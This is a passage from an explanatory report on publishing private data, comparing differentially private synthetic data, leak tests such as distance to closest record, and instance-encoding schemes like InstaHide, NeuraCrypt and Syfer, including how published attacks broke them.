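
### What the counts leave out

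The synthetic records contain only the relationships that the method measured and those that follow from them. Suppose a treatment helps women exactly as much as it harms men, and the hospital has equal numbers of each. Comparing recovery rates with and without the treatment across all patients would show no effect. Synthetic records could match the real table on every pair of columns and still lead a researcher to conclude that the treatment does nothing for either sex.

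Synthetic records can also be impossible. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023) ran MST on 27,253 census records at ε = 10 and found that the output broke some of the rules that children's records should follow. A publisher could correct obvious mistakes, such as a married five-year-old, without using more of the privacy budget, but it couldn't restore a missing relationship between variables that it didn't know about.

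AIM can give users an estimate of how large its errors are likely to be. The calculation uses only the noisy counts, so it causes no further loss of privacy. But the error bounds cover only the combinations on the publisher's list and their subsets. People who use the data for an unplanned purpose get no such bound, even though allowing such uses is one of the main reasons to publish records.

Synthetic records also represent rare groups poorly. If the hospital splits its 200 patients with the rare disease by sex and 20 age bands, it gets 40 cells with an average of 5 patients each. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 would hide any pattern in them. AIM would probably use simpler counts instead, so the synthetic patients with the rare disease would have roughly the same age distribution as the other patients.

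These methods handle numeric columns poorly because they sort numbers into ranges before counting. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) tested the methods on a California housing dataset. At an ε of 1 or below, a model trained on data from MST or AIM made worse predictions than always guessing the average. At ε = 10, it was about half as useful as a model trained on the real data.

### A limit on fast methods

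Synthetic records could preserve missing relationships if the algorithm matched more of them, but Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved that this is hard even for pairs of columns. No fast DP algorithm can take any table of yes-or-no columns and always produce synthetic records that approximately match every two-way marginal. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. According to *Private Synthetic Data Generation in Bounded Memory* (2024), the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on them.

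*Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026) explains that an earlier result by Dwork and colleagues needed contrived questions. Ullman and Vadhan's result matters more because it concerns relationships between pairs of columns, which are about the simplest anyone would want.

Producing the records is the hard part. Forty yes-or-no columns form only 780 pairs, and a computer can add noise to all their counts in an instant. But those columns allow about a trillion possible records, and in the worst case there is no quick way to find a set of them that fits the noisy counts. A publisher who needs the counts for every pair can therefore publish the noisy counts instead of synthetic records.

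The theorem also leaves room for slow algorithms, which may be fine for a table with few columns. *Privacy of synthetic data* (2021) describes two ways to get a fast algorithm: settle for typical data instead of the worst possible data, or for most marginals instead of all of them. AIM makes a similar compromise. Counting every pair of columns can make its model as large as the full list of possible records, so by default it rejects any combination of columns that would take the model above 80 megabytes.

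### Text and images

Methods that count values in columns don't work for X-rays or doctors' notes. One alternative is to take a generator already trained on public data, fine-tune it on the private records with DP-SGD, and sample from it. The samples have the same privacy guarantee as the fine-tuned generator.

*DPImageBench* (2025) tested this on several image collections by training classifiers on the synthetic images and measuring their accuracy on real ones. For PDP-Diffusion, which pretrains on public images, accuracy on microscope images of possible tumours was 86.0% at ε = 1 and 87.6% at ε = 10. These figures are slightly high because the classifier was chosen for its accuracy on the real test images. Choosing it with synthetic images lowered them by two or three points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories of object, accuracy was only 4.4% at ε = 1 and 18.6% at ε = 10. A hospital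 that wants to share images of two clearly different kinds therefore has a much better chance of producing useful synthetic data than one with images of a hundred rare conditions.

The other main method, Private Evolution, does no training. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) credits Lin, Gopi and colleagues with the original version, for images, and Xie and colleagues with the one for text. It works like this:

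1. Ask an existing generator for a batch of candidates, such as invented clinical notes.
2. For each private record, find the most similar candidate and give it one vote.
3. Add noise to the vote totals and keep the candidates with the most votes.
4. Ask the generator for variations on the winners, then return to step 2.

Each record adds one vote per round, so the noise can be small, although the privacy loss adds up over the rounds. *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out that the private records never enter the generator. The hospital could therefore use a commercial model that it can't download, run by a company it doesn't trust.

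Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with their own in *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*. Their method turns each private text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar texts, and adds noise to the centre of each group. It then steers a language model towards texts that match the noisy centres. All three methods used the same two language models to generate 2,000 texts at ε = 1.

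For PubMed, a collection of 75,316 medical abstracts, the score is how often a small model trained on the synthetic text correctly predicted the next word in real abstracts. For peer reviews of AI papers, the score is how well a classifier predicted the reviewer's rating, measured by macro-F1, which weights the five possible ratings equally.

| Method at ε = 1 | PubMed (LLaDA) | PubMed (Dream) | Reviews (LLaDA) | Reviews (Dream) |
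|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Evolution | 22.2% | 20.5% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| DP fine-tuning | 25.5% | 25.2% | 20.1% | 29.2% |
| Guided diffusion | 32.7% | 32.9% | 24.9% | 28.7% |

Training on the real abstracts gave 34.6%, so guided diffusion came close. The older methods did better than in the table when run in their usual implementations with other generators. Private Evolution scored 27.9% and DP fine-tuning 31.1%. Removing all the noise from Private Evolution raised its score only to 28.6%. Its weakness is therefore the supply of candidates, and a larger ε wouldn't help much.

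### Style without facts

In these results, DP text looks nearly as good as real text, but next-word prediction mostly measures whether the style is right. The generators may also have already been trained on the PubMed abstracts, since the abstracts are older than the models. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) sought a test that a model could pass only by learning something new from the private data.

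Liu and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, to make synthetic versions of two collections of about 200,000 texts each. One collection describes invented creatures similar to Pokémon, and the other consists of news articles published after the model's training data ends. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the synthetic texts and asked it questions. About 200 of the original texts mention each fact about the creatures, and at least 200 articles support each news question, so none of these facts is private to one person.

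| What the model trained on | Creatures: correct answers | News: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real texts | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic texts, no DP | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text can preserve facts, but the DP versions lost nearly all of them. On news, the model trained on text at ε = 10 did worse than the model with no new training. The DP texts still resembled the originals, however. On a similarity scale where 1 is best, the score for the creature texts fell only from 0.83 without DP to 0.73 at ε = 10.

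Private Evolution did no better. With a smaller model and ε = 10, training on its texts led to 0.2% correct answers about the creatures, compared with 1.0% without training. Private Evolution can only choose among candidates that the generator produces, and a generator that has no information about a creature is very unlikely to describe it correctly by chance.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model directly on the real texts with DP, and it learned only slightly more than it had from the synthetic texts. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from private training rather than from generating synthetic text. They suspect gradient clipping, because unexpected names and numbers produce the largest gradients. Ramesh and colleagues found the same difficulty when they tried to teach DP models new facts.

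The usefulness of publishing synthetic text depends largely on what the text is for. *DP-SelFT* (2026) notes that models trained on DP synthetic text sometimes come close to models trained with DP on the real text. Synthetic medical notes might be good enough to train a model to sort real notes by department. They would be a poor way to tell other hospitals about a new drug's side effects, even if hundreds of the real notes mentioned those effects.

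The guarantee doesn't cover anything that the generator memorised in pretraining, as with Peter W.'s phone number. In *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs*, Maurya and Priyanshu (2025) imagine a company publishing synthetic financial records with a DP guarantee, and researchers finding real customers' names and email addresses in them two days later.

### Synthetic data without differential privacy

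Many publishers don't use DP and instead test the synthetic data for leaks. In 2022 Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso published the first systematic study of membership inference against synthetic tables. They found that people with unusual records were especially vulnerable, and concluded that synthetic data rarely gives strong anonymity. Generators have changed a lot since then, but publishers' tests are often still much weaker than the attacks.

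The most popular test is distance to closest record (DCR). The publisher measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest real record in the training data, then does the same for a holdout set of real records that the generator never saw. The data passes if the closest synthetic records (usually those at the 5th percentile) are no closer to the training data than the closest holdout records are. The rationale is that the synthetic data is then no more like the training data than other real people's records are.

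Yao and colleagues tried three older generators on three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed a strict version of the test that combines distance to closest record (DCR) with two similar scores. They then ran a membership inference attack, which trains a thousand generators, half with the target record and half without, and learns to tell the two groups' outputs apart.

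For one combination, they attacked all 1,000 people in the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but their attack reached at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54, although every dataset had passed. They also attacked TabDDPM, a newer diffusion model for tables. With access to the trained model, they identified more than 20% of the members in each of ten datasets with no false positives, although all ten had passed the DCR test.

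The Dutch record shows why the test fails. DCR adds up the differences across all the columns, so one revealing value barely changes the result. The synthetic records from the Netherlands weren't the ones most similar to the real person's. Average distance also had no clear relationship with how well the attacks worked. The scores themselves can leak information, since publishers compute them from private data. Yao and colleagues cite work by Ganev and De Cristofaro in which attackers rebuilt entire training records by repeatedly querying a generator and its scores.

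Publishers have reason to use distance scores because good attacks take a lot of computation. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes a company that releases new synthetic data every week from billions of records and can't train a thousand generators each time. This is a fair objection to using the attacks, but it doesn't make distance scores more accurate.

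Such a test does less harm when it supplements a DP guarantee. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) used AIM to make synthetic versions of behavioural health data at ε = 10, then ran a closest-distance attack on eight people who were easy to identify in the originals and found no meaningful leakage. If the attack was too weak to find a leak, those people still had the protection of ε = 10. Without DP, the test would have been the only evidence that the synthetic data protected their privacy.

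### The case for publishing without it

Vendors argue that DP makes synthetic data less realistic. MOSTLY AI, which sells synthetic data software with optional DP, trained a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones. A score of 50% would mean that the classifier couldn't tell them apart. It scored about 53% without DP and 58% with the default DP settings. This loss of realism is small enough to be an argument for leaving DP on.

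A better argument is that an attacker's success often depends little on whose records are in the data. Golob and colleagues attacked synthetic versions of 1,000 census records. The attacker knew everything in a person's record except whether their income was high, and used the synthetic data to guess that. They ran the attack on people in the training data and on others from the same population. Accuracy scores are adjusted so that always guessing the more common answer gives 50%.

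| Generator | People in the data | Other people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM, no DP | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop, no DP | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN, no DP | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

Synthpop, an older statistical method, revealed about as much about people outside its training data as about people in it. As with the smoker's insurance, that wouldn't be a breach under DP. TabDDPM revealed about as much as Synthpop did about people outside the training data, but it had also memorised the data itself.

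MST's results at ε = 1,000 are also encouraging for people who don't use DP. In a wider test on 10,000 records, where the attacker had to guess many columns, one attack scored 16.0 against MST at ε = 0.1, 24.1 at ε = 10 and 25.4 at ε = 1,000. Simple guessing scored about 10. MST learns only the distributions of single columns and some pairs of columns, so even with almost no noise it can't store a person's whole record. For this kind of method, much of the practical protection comes from how little it learns. Still, Golob and colleagues cite work in which membership inference against MST kept improving up to ε = 1,000.

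An average gap is also a poor guide to any one person's risk. CTGAN's was only 0.5, yet it was the generator that exposed the Dutch person. With TabDDPM, reconstruction worked 3.4 times as well on the most unusual tenth of people as on everyone else, and seven times as well on American Indians and Alaska Natives as on white people. With MST, every racial group's risk was within a factor of 1.5 of the average.

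So publishing without DP is most defensible when the generator is simple, the dataset is large and nobody in it stands out. A larger dataset helps a lot with diffusion models. When Golob and colleagues increased a diabetes dataset from 1,000 records to 100,000, the attack's score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1 to 47.7. *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, warns that small datasets and those with many unique records often look vulnerable whichever generator is used.

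The publisher should also keep the generator private. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that real products often let customers query the trained model, which gives attackers more to work with than a fixed set of records. Repeated releases are also a problem, because without DP there is no rule for adding up what they reveal.

The hospital's tables come close to meeting these conditions, but AIM would reduce their accuracy so little that there is hardly any reason to go without DP. DP would do more harm to the quality of synthetic X-rays, but the X-rays fall well short of the conditions. Image generators can memorise their training images, 20,000 images is a small collection, and 200 of the patients have a rare disease. If the hospital made synthetic X-rays without DP, it would be safer to share them only with researchers who had agreed not to attack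 them.

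## Publishing records passed through a random encoder

Synthetic X-rays lose some of the information in real ones. Instance encoding is an attempt to publish the real X-rays in a form that people can't read but software can still learn from. The hospital transforms each X-ray separately and publishes the results, usually with their labels. Most of the schemes below use a random encoder, whose secret weights work much like a password.

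### The case for encoded records

Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) designed *NeuraCrypt* to let hospitals post their scans online for anyone to use, because the shortage of public medical data keeps most machine learning researchers out of medicine. They argue that established methods don't allow this. In federated learning, hospitals keep their data and train a joint model by exchanging updates, so they have to coordinate and run the same software. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Yala, Quach and colleagues (2022), in *Syfer*, put the extra computation at 100 to 10,000 times that of running a model normally, which makes training impractical.

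Full encryption also hides more than the hospital needs to hide. *PEOPL* (Esfahanizadeh, Yala et al., 2023) points out that anyone told that a dataset contains chest X-rays already knows that most of the images show 24 ribs. If the hospital is also willing to publish the diagnoses, the encoder only has to protect the remaining information in the images.

If the encoder were secure, outsiders could use ordinary training software and try any kind of model, and the hospital wouldn't have to train anything itself. The hospital would also keep some control over the resulting models, because a model trained on encoded X-rays works only on encoded X-rays. To diagnose a new patient, someone would first have to run the patient's X-ray through the secret encoder.

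The hospital could instead add DP noise to each image, but this destroys most of the image's value. The Syfer paper tested DP-Image, a method that compresses each X-ray into a list of numbers, adds Laplace noise to the list and rebuilds an image from it. Yala and colleagues measured privacy with a metric called guesswork. The attacker has 10,000 original X-rays and the 10,000 published versions in scrambled order. She knows how the method works but not the secret weights or the noise. She ranks all 100 million possible pairs from most to least likely, and guesswork is the position of the first correct pair on her list. Ranking the pairs at random gives about 10,000, while a guesswork of 1 means her top choice was right.

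The AUCs in the table are averages for models that predicted four conditions from the published X-rays. Guessing scores 0.5.

| What the hospital publishes | Average guesswork | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original X-rays | – | 0.86 |
| DP-Image, noise scale 1 | 5 | 0.60 |
| DP-Image, noise scale 5 | 1,379 | 0.53 |
| Syfer before training | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Syfer | 8,476 | 0.78 |

DP-Image met Yala and colleagues' privacy standard only with the larger amount of noise, and the resulting models performed barely better than chance. This is expected, because noise added to each image separately has to meet the strict local definition of DP.

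But the test compares Syfer with DP at its weakest. When Mokhtari and colleagues added the noise during training instead, their model scored 0.787 on chest X-rays at ε = 8 without any pretraining, about the same as Syfer. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different X-rays, and a finished model doesn't give outsiders data to train their own models on. Still, a hospital that only wants a good diagnostic model can train it with DP, without using an encoder or settling for an AUC of 0.53.

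### InstaHide

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed a simpler scheme with no neural network in it, which took second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. It hides a private image in two steps:

1. Mix the image with several others, some private and some from a large public collection, by taking a weighted average of each pixel. Mix the labels of the private images with the same weights.
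2. Flip the sign of each pixel at random. (InstaHide first rescales the images so that pixel values fall on both sides of zero.)

Suppose the data owner uses InstaHide to mix four images equally, and one pixel has the values 0.8, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 in those images. The average is 0.3, so the data owner publishes either 0.3 or −0.3, depending on a coin flip. The data owner picks new partner images and new flips for every pass through the training data.

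Huang and colleagues had shown that mixing alone is easy to undo, so they added the sign flips. They argued that an attacker would then face a very hard computational problem, though they didn't claim that InstaHide was as strong as standard encryption. They also published 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images as a challenge for attackers.

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) solved it in under an hour. They undid the sign flips by taking each pixel's absolute value, so that 0.3 and −0.3 both became 0.3. This worked because the flips had hidden the sign of the original average but left its size visible.

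They then trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings shared a private image. Its 91% accuracy was enough to sort the encodings into 100 groups, one for each private image. Each private image had gone into about a hundred encodings, mixed with different images each time, so averaging a group blurs the other images into a grey background and leaves the shared one visible. To get sharper pictures, they read the mixing weights off the published labels and searched for the 100 images that best fit all 5,000 encodings, which recovered close copies of all 100 private images.

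The obvious repairs don't help. Mixing in more public images makes the attack work better, because a sum of more unrelated pictures is closer to plain noise, which is easy to average away. Publishing only one encoding per image prevents the grouping, but Carlini and colleagues found another attack that works if the attacker has the public collection. They trained a network to restore the missing signs, then looked for the public images that best matched the mixture and subtracted them. With three public images in each mixture, they identified all three in 69% of cases.

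### How NeuraCrypt works

InstaHide used only averages and sign flips, and its developers used new random choices for every encoding. NeuraCrypt uses a much more complicated transformation but applies the same one to the whole collection. It encodes an X-ray as follows:

1. Cut the X-ray, at 256 by 256 pixels, into 256 patches of 16 by 16.
2. Pass each patch through several layers with secret random weights. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and sets the negative results to zero. The patch ends up as a list of 2,048 numbers.
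3. Add a position vector, another secret list of random numbers. Each of the 256 locations has its own position vector, which is the same in every X-ray.
4. Pass the result through one more random layer.
5. Shuffle the 256 encoded patches, using a new order for every X-ray, and publish them with the X-ray's label.

A shadow at the top of a lung may mean something different from one at the bottom, so the encoding includes position vectors. They let a model learn from each patch's original location, even though the patches are published in random order.

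NeuraCrypt encodes an X-ray as 524,288 numbers, eight times the number of pixels in the greyscale original. It therefore relies on scrambling information rather than discarding it. Yala and colleagues assume that anyone who learned the encoder's secret weights could easily recover the original images.

They tested the encodings by training models to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from two large collections, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and CheXpert from Stanford. The scores are average AUCs on test images from both collections.

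| Training data | Original X-rays | Encoded X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Both, with one shared encoder | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Both, with a separate secret encoder for each | – | 0.82 |

Encoding did not hurt performance in these tests, and the small gains over the original X-rays are probably due to chance. In the last row, a model trained on both hospitals' encodings did better than a model trained on either set alone, even though the hospitals never shared a secret. The labels make this possible because they let the model learn that quite different patterns in the two hospitals' encodings can mean the same condition, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart.

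All these models were small, with a single main layer. The best published model for CheXpert scores 0.937 on that collection's standard test, so the table doesn't show that a hospital wanting the best possible accuracy could encode its data without losing any. The shuffled patches also limit outsiders to models that ignore the order of their inputs, which somewhat weakens the claim that outsiders can use any ordinary tool.

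Pooling also weakens the hospital's control over who can use the results. *NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021) describes how a company with a few labelled X-rays could make its own random encoder, add its encoded X-rays to the hospitals' published ones, and train a model it can use. The company would benefit from the hospitals' data without asking them for anything.

### Why its developers expected it to be secure

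Yala and colleagues proved that an ideal encoder would be perfectly private. For a hospital's X-rays, such an encoder would secretly swap every possible X-ray for a randomly chosen one with the same diagnosis. The published "encoding" of an X-ray showing pneumonia would be another X-ray showing pneumonia, and an attacker would learn from it only that the patient has pneumonia.

Nobody can build this ideal encoder, because it requires a list of all possible X-rays and their correct diagnoses. A hospital with such a list wouldn't need to train a model. NeuraCrypt uses a deep random network instead, in the hope that it comes close enough. The NeuraCrypt paper proves that applying one random encoder after another never reduces privacy, which is an argument for using many layers. But it also says that the ideal encoder's guarantee doesn't extend to NeuraCrypt, so NeuraCrypt's security had to be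 tested by attacking it.

The NeuraCrypt paper tested an attack in which the attacker has all the original X-rays and trains an imitation encoder until its outputs, as a group, look as much as possible like the published encodings. The imitation worked fairly well against an encoder with a single layer. Against NeuraCrypt, its errors were more than four times as large as those from predicting the average encoding for every X-ray. A detector for fluid in the lungs, trained using the imitation, scored 0.52 on the real encodings, about the same as guessing. The researchers then set public challenges so that others could try to break the encoding.

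### How the attack works

About two months later, Carlini and colleagues solved one of the challenges. In this challenge, the attacker has to match a set of X-rays to their scrambled encodings, in a game much like the one on which guesswork is based. She knows NeuraCrypt's design but not the secret weights. The researchers' attack starts with a very weak clue and builds on it.

Random weights scramble a patch's numbers but don't hide all of its statistics. For example, a patch with large pixel values tends to produce encoded numbers that are more spread out. Carlini and colleagues summarised each original patch and each encoded patch by its average and several measures of how its numbers were distributed. They could make as many NeuraCrypt encoders as they wanted, so they had unlimited pairs of patches and encodings for training two networks to judge whether an original patch and an encoded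 patch belonged together. The networks were right up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each X-ray has 256 patches, which each give a weak clue but together give a strong one. The attacker doesn't know the order of the encoded patches, but she can use a standard algorithm to find the pairing that makes the two sets of patches fit best, then score the whole image by how well they fit. This score separated true pairs of images from false ones with over 95% accuracy.

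With 10,000 candidates for each encoding, even a test that was 99% accurate would accept about a hundred wrong X-rays along with the right one. When Carlini and colleagues used the scores to match the whole collection, only about 2% of the matches were correct.

The position vectors then leaked information about the shuffle. Each location has its own vector, which is added to the patch there in every X-ray, so two encoded patches from the same location resemble each other slightly, whatever the X-rays show. Without any original X-rays, the attacker can take one encoded X-ray as a reference and rearrange the patches of all the others to match its order.

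All the encodings are now in the same order, but the attacker doesn't yet know which position in that order is the top left corner of the image. She works this out from her existing matches, most of which are wrong. The wrong matches support different arrangements at random, while the few correct ones all support the true arrangement, so the true one has the most support across the whole collection. She can then compare corresponding patches and match the images again, much more accurately. This raised the share of correct matches to about half, and repeating the procedure raised it to 100%.

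The attacker can also learn the encoder itself. She starts with random weights and adjusts them until they turn each original X-ray into the encoding she matched to it. Some wrong matches do little harm, because neural networks can learn well despite errors in their training data. Each correct pair supplies about half a million known outputs, and the encoder has roughly 30 million weights, so Carlini and colleagues calculate that about 60 pairs are enough to determine all the weights.

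The attack was developed on ordinary photographs and run on X-rays only when the challenge came out. It correctly matched all 14,643 challenge images in under six hours on one machine. Making the encoder deeper didn't stop the attack, which was also perfect on 10,000 photographs whether the encoder had 2, 7 or 15 layers.

NeuraCrypt's developers had given their own attacker the same originals, and it failed. Their results were honest but showed only that one attack didn't work. Carlini and colleagues also think this kind of weakness was predictable. A model can learn from the encodings only because those of similar X-rays have something in common, and an attacker can exploit that too.

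### What the attacker needs to have

In a reply printed in the same paper, NeuraCrypt's developers accept that the attack solves the matching game, and blame the step that sets negative numbers to zero. But they say the game was only an intermediate challenge, since an attacker who already has every original X-ray has no reason to attack. In their main challenge, which they say remains unsolved, the attacker has only the encodings and some X-rays of other people. They accept that a real attacker might get a few of the originals, but say this would still be closer to the main challenge than to the matching game.

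They are right that the attack doesn't let someone who has only the published files see anyone's X-ray. Carlini and colleagues agree, writing that for now it is safe to use NeuraCrypt where only the encoded images are ever released.

But that condition is hard to meet. Cryptographers long ago stopped assuming that attackers never see an original message, and the assumption is especially weak in a hospital. Any of the 20,000 patients can ask for a copy of their own X-ray. Other clinics and insurers may have copies, and so may researchers who received some of the images for an earlier study.

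An attacker who has a known patient's original X-ray and matches it to its encoding learns that the patient was in the collection and what label the hospital published. For example, an insurer that holds an old X-ray from a claim could learn a diagnosis that the hospital's radiologist made and the insurer never saw. The attacker could also use matched pairs of X-rays and encodings to learn the encoder and expose other patients. Carlini and colleagues calculate that 60 of the 20,000 patients could supply enough pairs to expose the other 19,940.

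Nobody has shown that this would work with so few originals. The figure of 60 comes from counting the unknown weights, and it assumes the attacker knows which encodings belong to the 60 patients. In the experiments, the attacker had all the originals, and the early steps used thousands of them to overcome the errors in those steps. So the risk lies somewhere between the matching game and the main challenge, and the experiments don't show how many originals an attacker would need.

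The two groups also disagree about whether the main challenge, which asks the attacker to imitate the secret encoder, is a sensible test. Carlini and colleagues describe a scheme that publishes each original image in full next to a long string of random-looking numbers. The scheme hides nothing, but it would pass because nobody could predict the numbers for a new image. NeuraCrypt's developers answer that recovering the original images would also count as solving their challenge, so the scheme would fail. With that rule the challenge seems reasonable, but it still tests security only against attackers who have no originals.

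A hospital also has to consider attacks that don't exist yet. If someone finds a better attack on NeuraCrypt in ten years, the hospital can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The guarantee of a DP release also holds against attacks invented later.

### Syfer

Much of the same group developed Syfer and judged it by the harder test, in which the attacker has all the original images. Their results confirm that random layers alone don't pass. The untrained version's guesswork was 1.7, so the attacker's first or second guess was usually right, and InstaHide's guesswork was exactly 1.

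Syfer's answer is to put a trained layer in front of each group of random ones. The trained layers are public, and the hospital makes up only the random weights. Yala and colleagues trained the public layers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, using two opposing goals:

- A simulated attacker tries to match X-rays to their encodings, facing new random weights each time. The trained layers change so as to make her fail.
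- A decoder tries to rebuild the X-rays from encodings made with one fixed set of random weights. The trained layers change so as to help it succeed.

The decoder stops Syfer from hiding the X-rays by destroying the information in them. The design exploits a difference between researchers and attackers. Someone training a diagnostic model sees thousands of labelled examples from a single encoder and needs to learn only that one, while an attacker must interpret an encoder without any matched examples.

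On X-rays from a different hospital, the trained layers raised guesswork from 1.7 to 8,476, close to the 10,000 that random guessing would give. Attackers built with two other types of neural network did no better. This protection lowered the average AUC from 0.84 to 0.78, while NeuraCrypt's apparent protection came with no such loss.

Those guesswork figures are for X-rays published without diagnoses, which would be of little use for training a diagnostic model. When Yala and colleagues published the diagnoses too, guesswork collapsed, so they hide the diagnoses as well. The hospital calls one group "A" and the other "B" and doesn't say which has the disease. A model can still learn to tell A from B, and the hospital translates its predictions.

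| Condition | Guesswork with labels hidden | Guesswork with labels public |
|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 3,617 | 47 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 1,697 | 36 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 9,834 | 42 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 13,189 | 80 |

The left-hand figures overstate how many guesses the best possible attack needs. Either A means ill or B does, so an attacker could run the public-label attack once under each assumption and take guesses from the two lists in turn. One of those lists is what she would have had with public labels, so she needs at most twice as many guesses. That is an average of no more than 72 for consolidation and 160 for atelectasis, rather than thousands. The attacker that Yala and colleagues trained did not find this strategy.

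A guesswork of 160 is still far better for privacy than a guesswork of 1, and it doesn't mean that anyone can read the X-rays. But the attack that broke NeuraCrypt began with about 2% of its matches correct, so the small size of the leak isn't very reassuring.

Hiding the labels also requires the two groups to be the same size, since otherwise anyone could tell which group had the rare disease by counting. To publish data on the 200 patients with the rare disease, the hospital would have to pair them with 200 others and leave out the remaining 19,600.

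Yala and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker might succeed where theirs failed, and that Syfer may not protect images very different from the ones they tested. They also assume that attackers can't get the hospital to encode images for them. No later attack on Syfer seems to have been published, but this is weak evidence of security, because few people may have tried to break it.

### PEOPL

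PEOPL reuses NeuraCrypt's encoder for images, with the same accuracy figures, and adds a version for text. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues measure privacy by the attacker's average uncertainty about which encoder the hospital chose. If the attacker can't tell which of four equally likely encoders the hospital chose, the score is two bits. As before, applying one random encoder after another can't lower the score.

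Nobody can calculate this score for a real neural network. Testing the encoder with a particular attack gives only an upper limit on the score, because a better attack might leave less uncertainty. *PEOPL* offers the theory as a guide for designing encoders, gives no guarantee against all attackers, and warns that the scheme "should not be used in real-world sensitive settings today".

It also states that the scheme might be secure only if the attacker has none of the private records. A hospital would have to leave out every X-ray it had ever published in another form. To test what happens when the attacker does have some of the records, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues ran a matching attack on an encoder with seven layers. The attack reached 89% accuracy, and they then used matched pairs to recover a close copy of the encoder. The scheme's developers therefore now agree that it fails against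 an attacker who has the originals.

The text version of the encoder worked less well for training models than the image version. The researchers split 4,916 text messages between two imaginary owners and trained models to detect spam. Models trained on each owner's original messages had AUCs of 0.99 and 0.98, and those trained on the encoded messages had 0.89 and 0.90. Pooling the two owners' encoded messages gave 0.87, slightly worse than using either set alone. Pooling encoded X-rays helped two hospitals, but this result shows that pooling doesn't help with every kind of data.

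### Attacks that need no originals

The defence of NeuraCrypt and PEOPL depends on the difficulty of attacking encodings without any of the originals. In 2021 NeuraCrypt's developers suggested that a better attack might translate between encodings and originals using a method developed for languages. Researchers had trained software to translate between two languages without any translated sentences, by relying on the similar ways words relate to each other in both.

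Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something similar for text in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and companies store many of them for search. Different models produce embeddings that look unrelated. Jha and colleagues imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the original texts nor access to the model that produced the embeddings. She can, however, run another embedding model on texts of her own.

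Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate the stolen embeddings into the ones her own model would have produced. She has no matched examples to learn from, so she trains the network to meet several other conditions. The translated embeddings, as a group, should be indistinguishable from real ones. Translating an embedding there and back should recover the original. Texts whose embeddings were close together before translation should still have close embeddings afterwards.

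Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, with no texts in common between the two models. They then tested it on 8,192 patient records, counting a translation as correct if it was closer to that record's true embedding than to any other record's. Guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time. vec2vec got 60% right when translating from a model called Granite to one called GTR, but only 1% from GTR to one called E5. On ordinary text like that used in training, it usually got more than 90% right. After translating the embeddings, an attacker can use existing tools to work out what the texts were about. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) tackles the same problem with linear transformations, a much simpler kind of translation.

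Translation with vec2vec works because the models involved have all learned, from large amounts of text, which passages have similar meanings. A random encoder has learned nothing, so vec2vec is not an attack on NeuraCrypt or Syfer. However, an attacker on NeuraCrypt knows the encoder's exact design and can make millions of examples, while vec2vec's attacker knows almost nothing about the model behind the stolen data. Jha and colleagues' results make it harder to argue that encodings are safe simply because the attacker has no originals to compare them with.

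Most new schemes still rely on the same kind of evidence as InstaHide did six years earlier. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) write in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* that most developers of encoders, including encoders with random weights, support their claims by testing against a few known attacks, without proving that a better attack would fail.

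## What can be proved about encoded records

The hospital could require its encoder to satisfy differential privacy instead of relying on failed attacks as evidence. Because the encoder transforms each X-ray separately, it would have to meet the strict local definition, under which any two X-rays produce any given encoding with nearly equal probability.

Researchers can therefore learn very little from one encoding. If half the X-rays show pneumonia and ε = 1 for replacing one X-ray with another, no model can predict pneumonia from an encoding with more than e/(1 + e), or 73%, accuracy. The same ε also has to cover all the other findings in the image. For ten independent yes-or-no facts about an X-ray, each equally likely to be true or false, the chance of getting all ten right is at most 0.27%, compared with 0.10% for random guessing. DP treats all features alike, so it hides those that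 reveal a tumour along with those that identify the patient.

### Telling encodings apart

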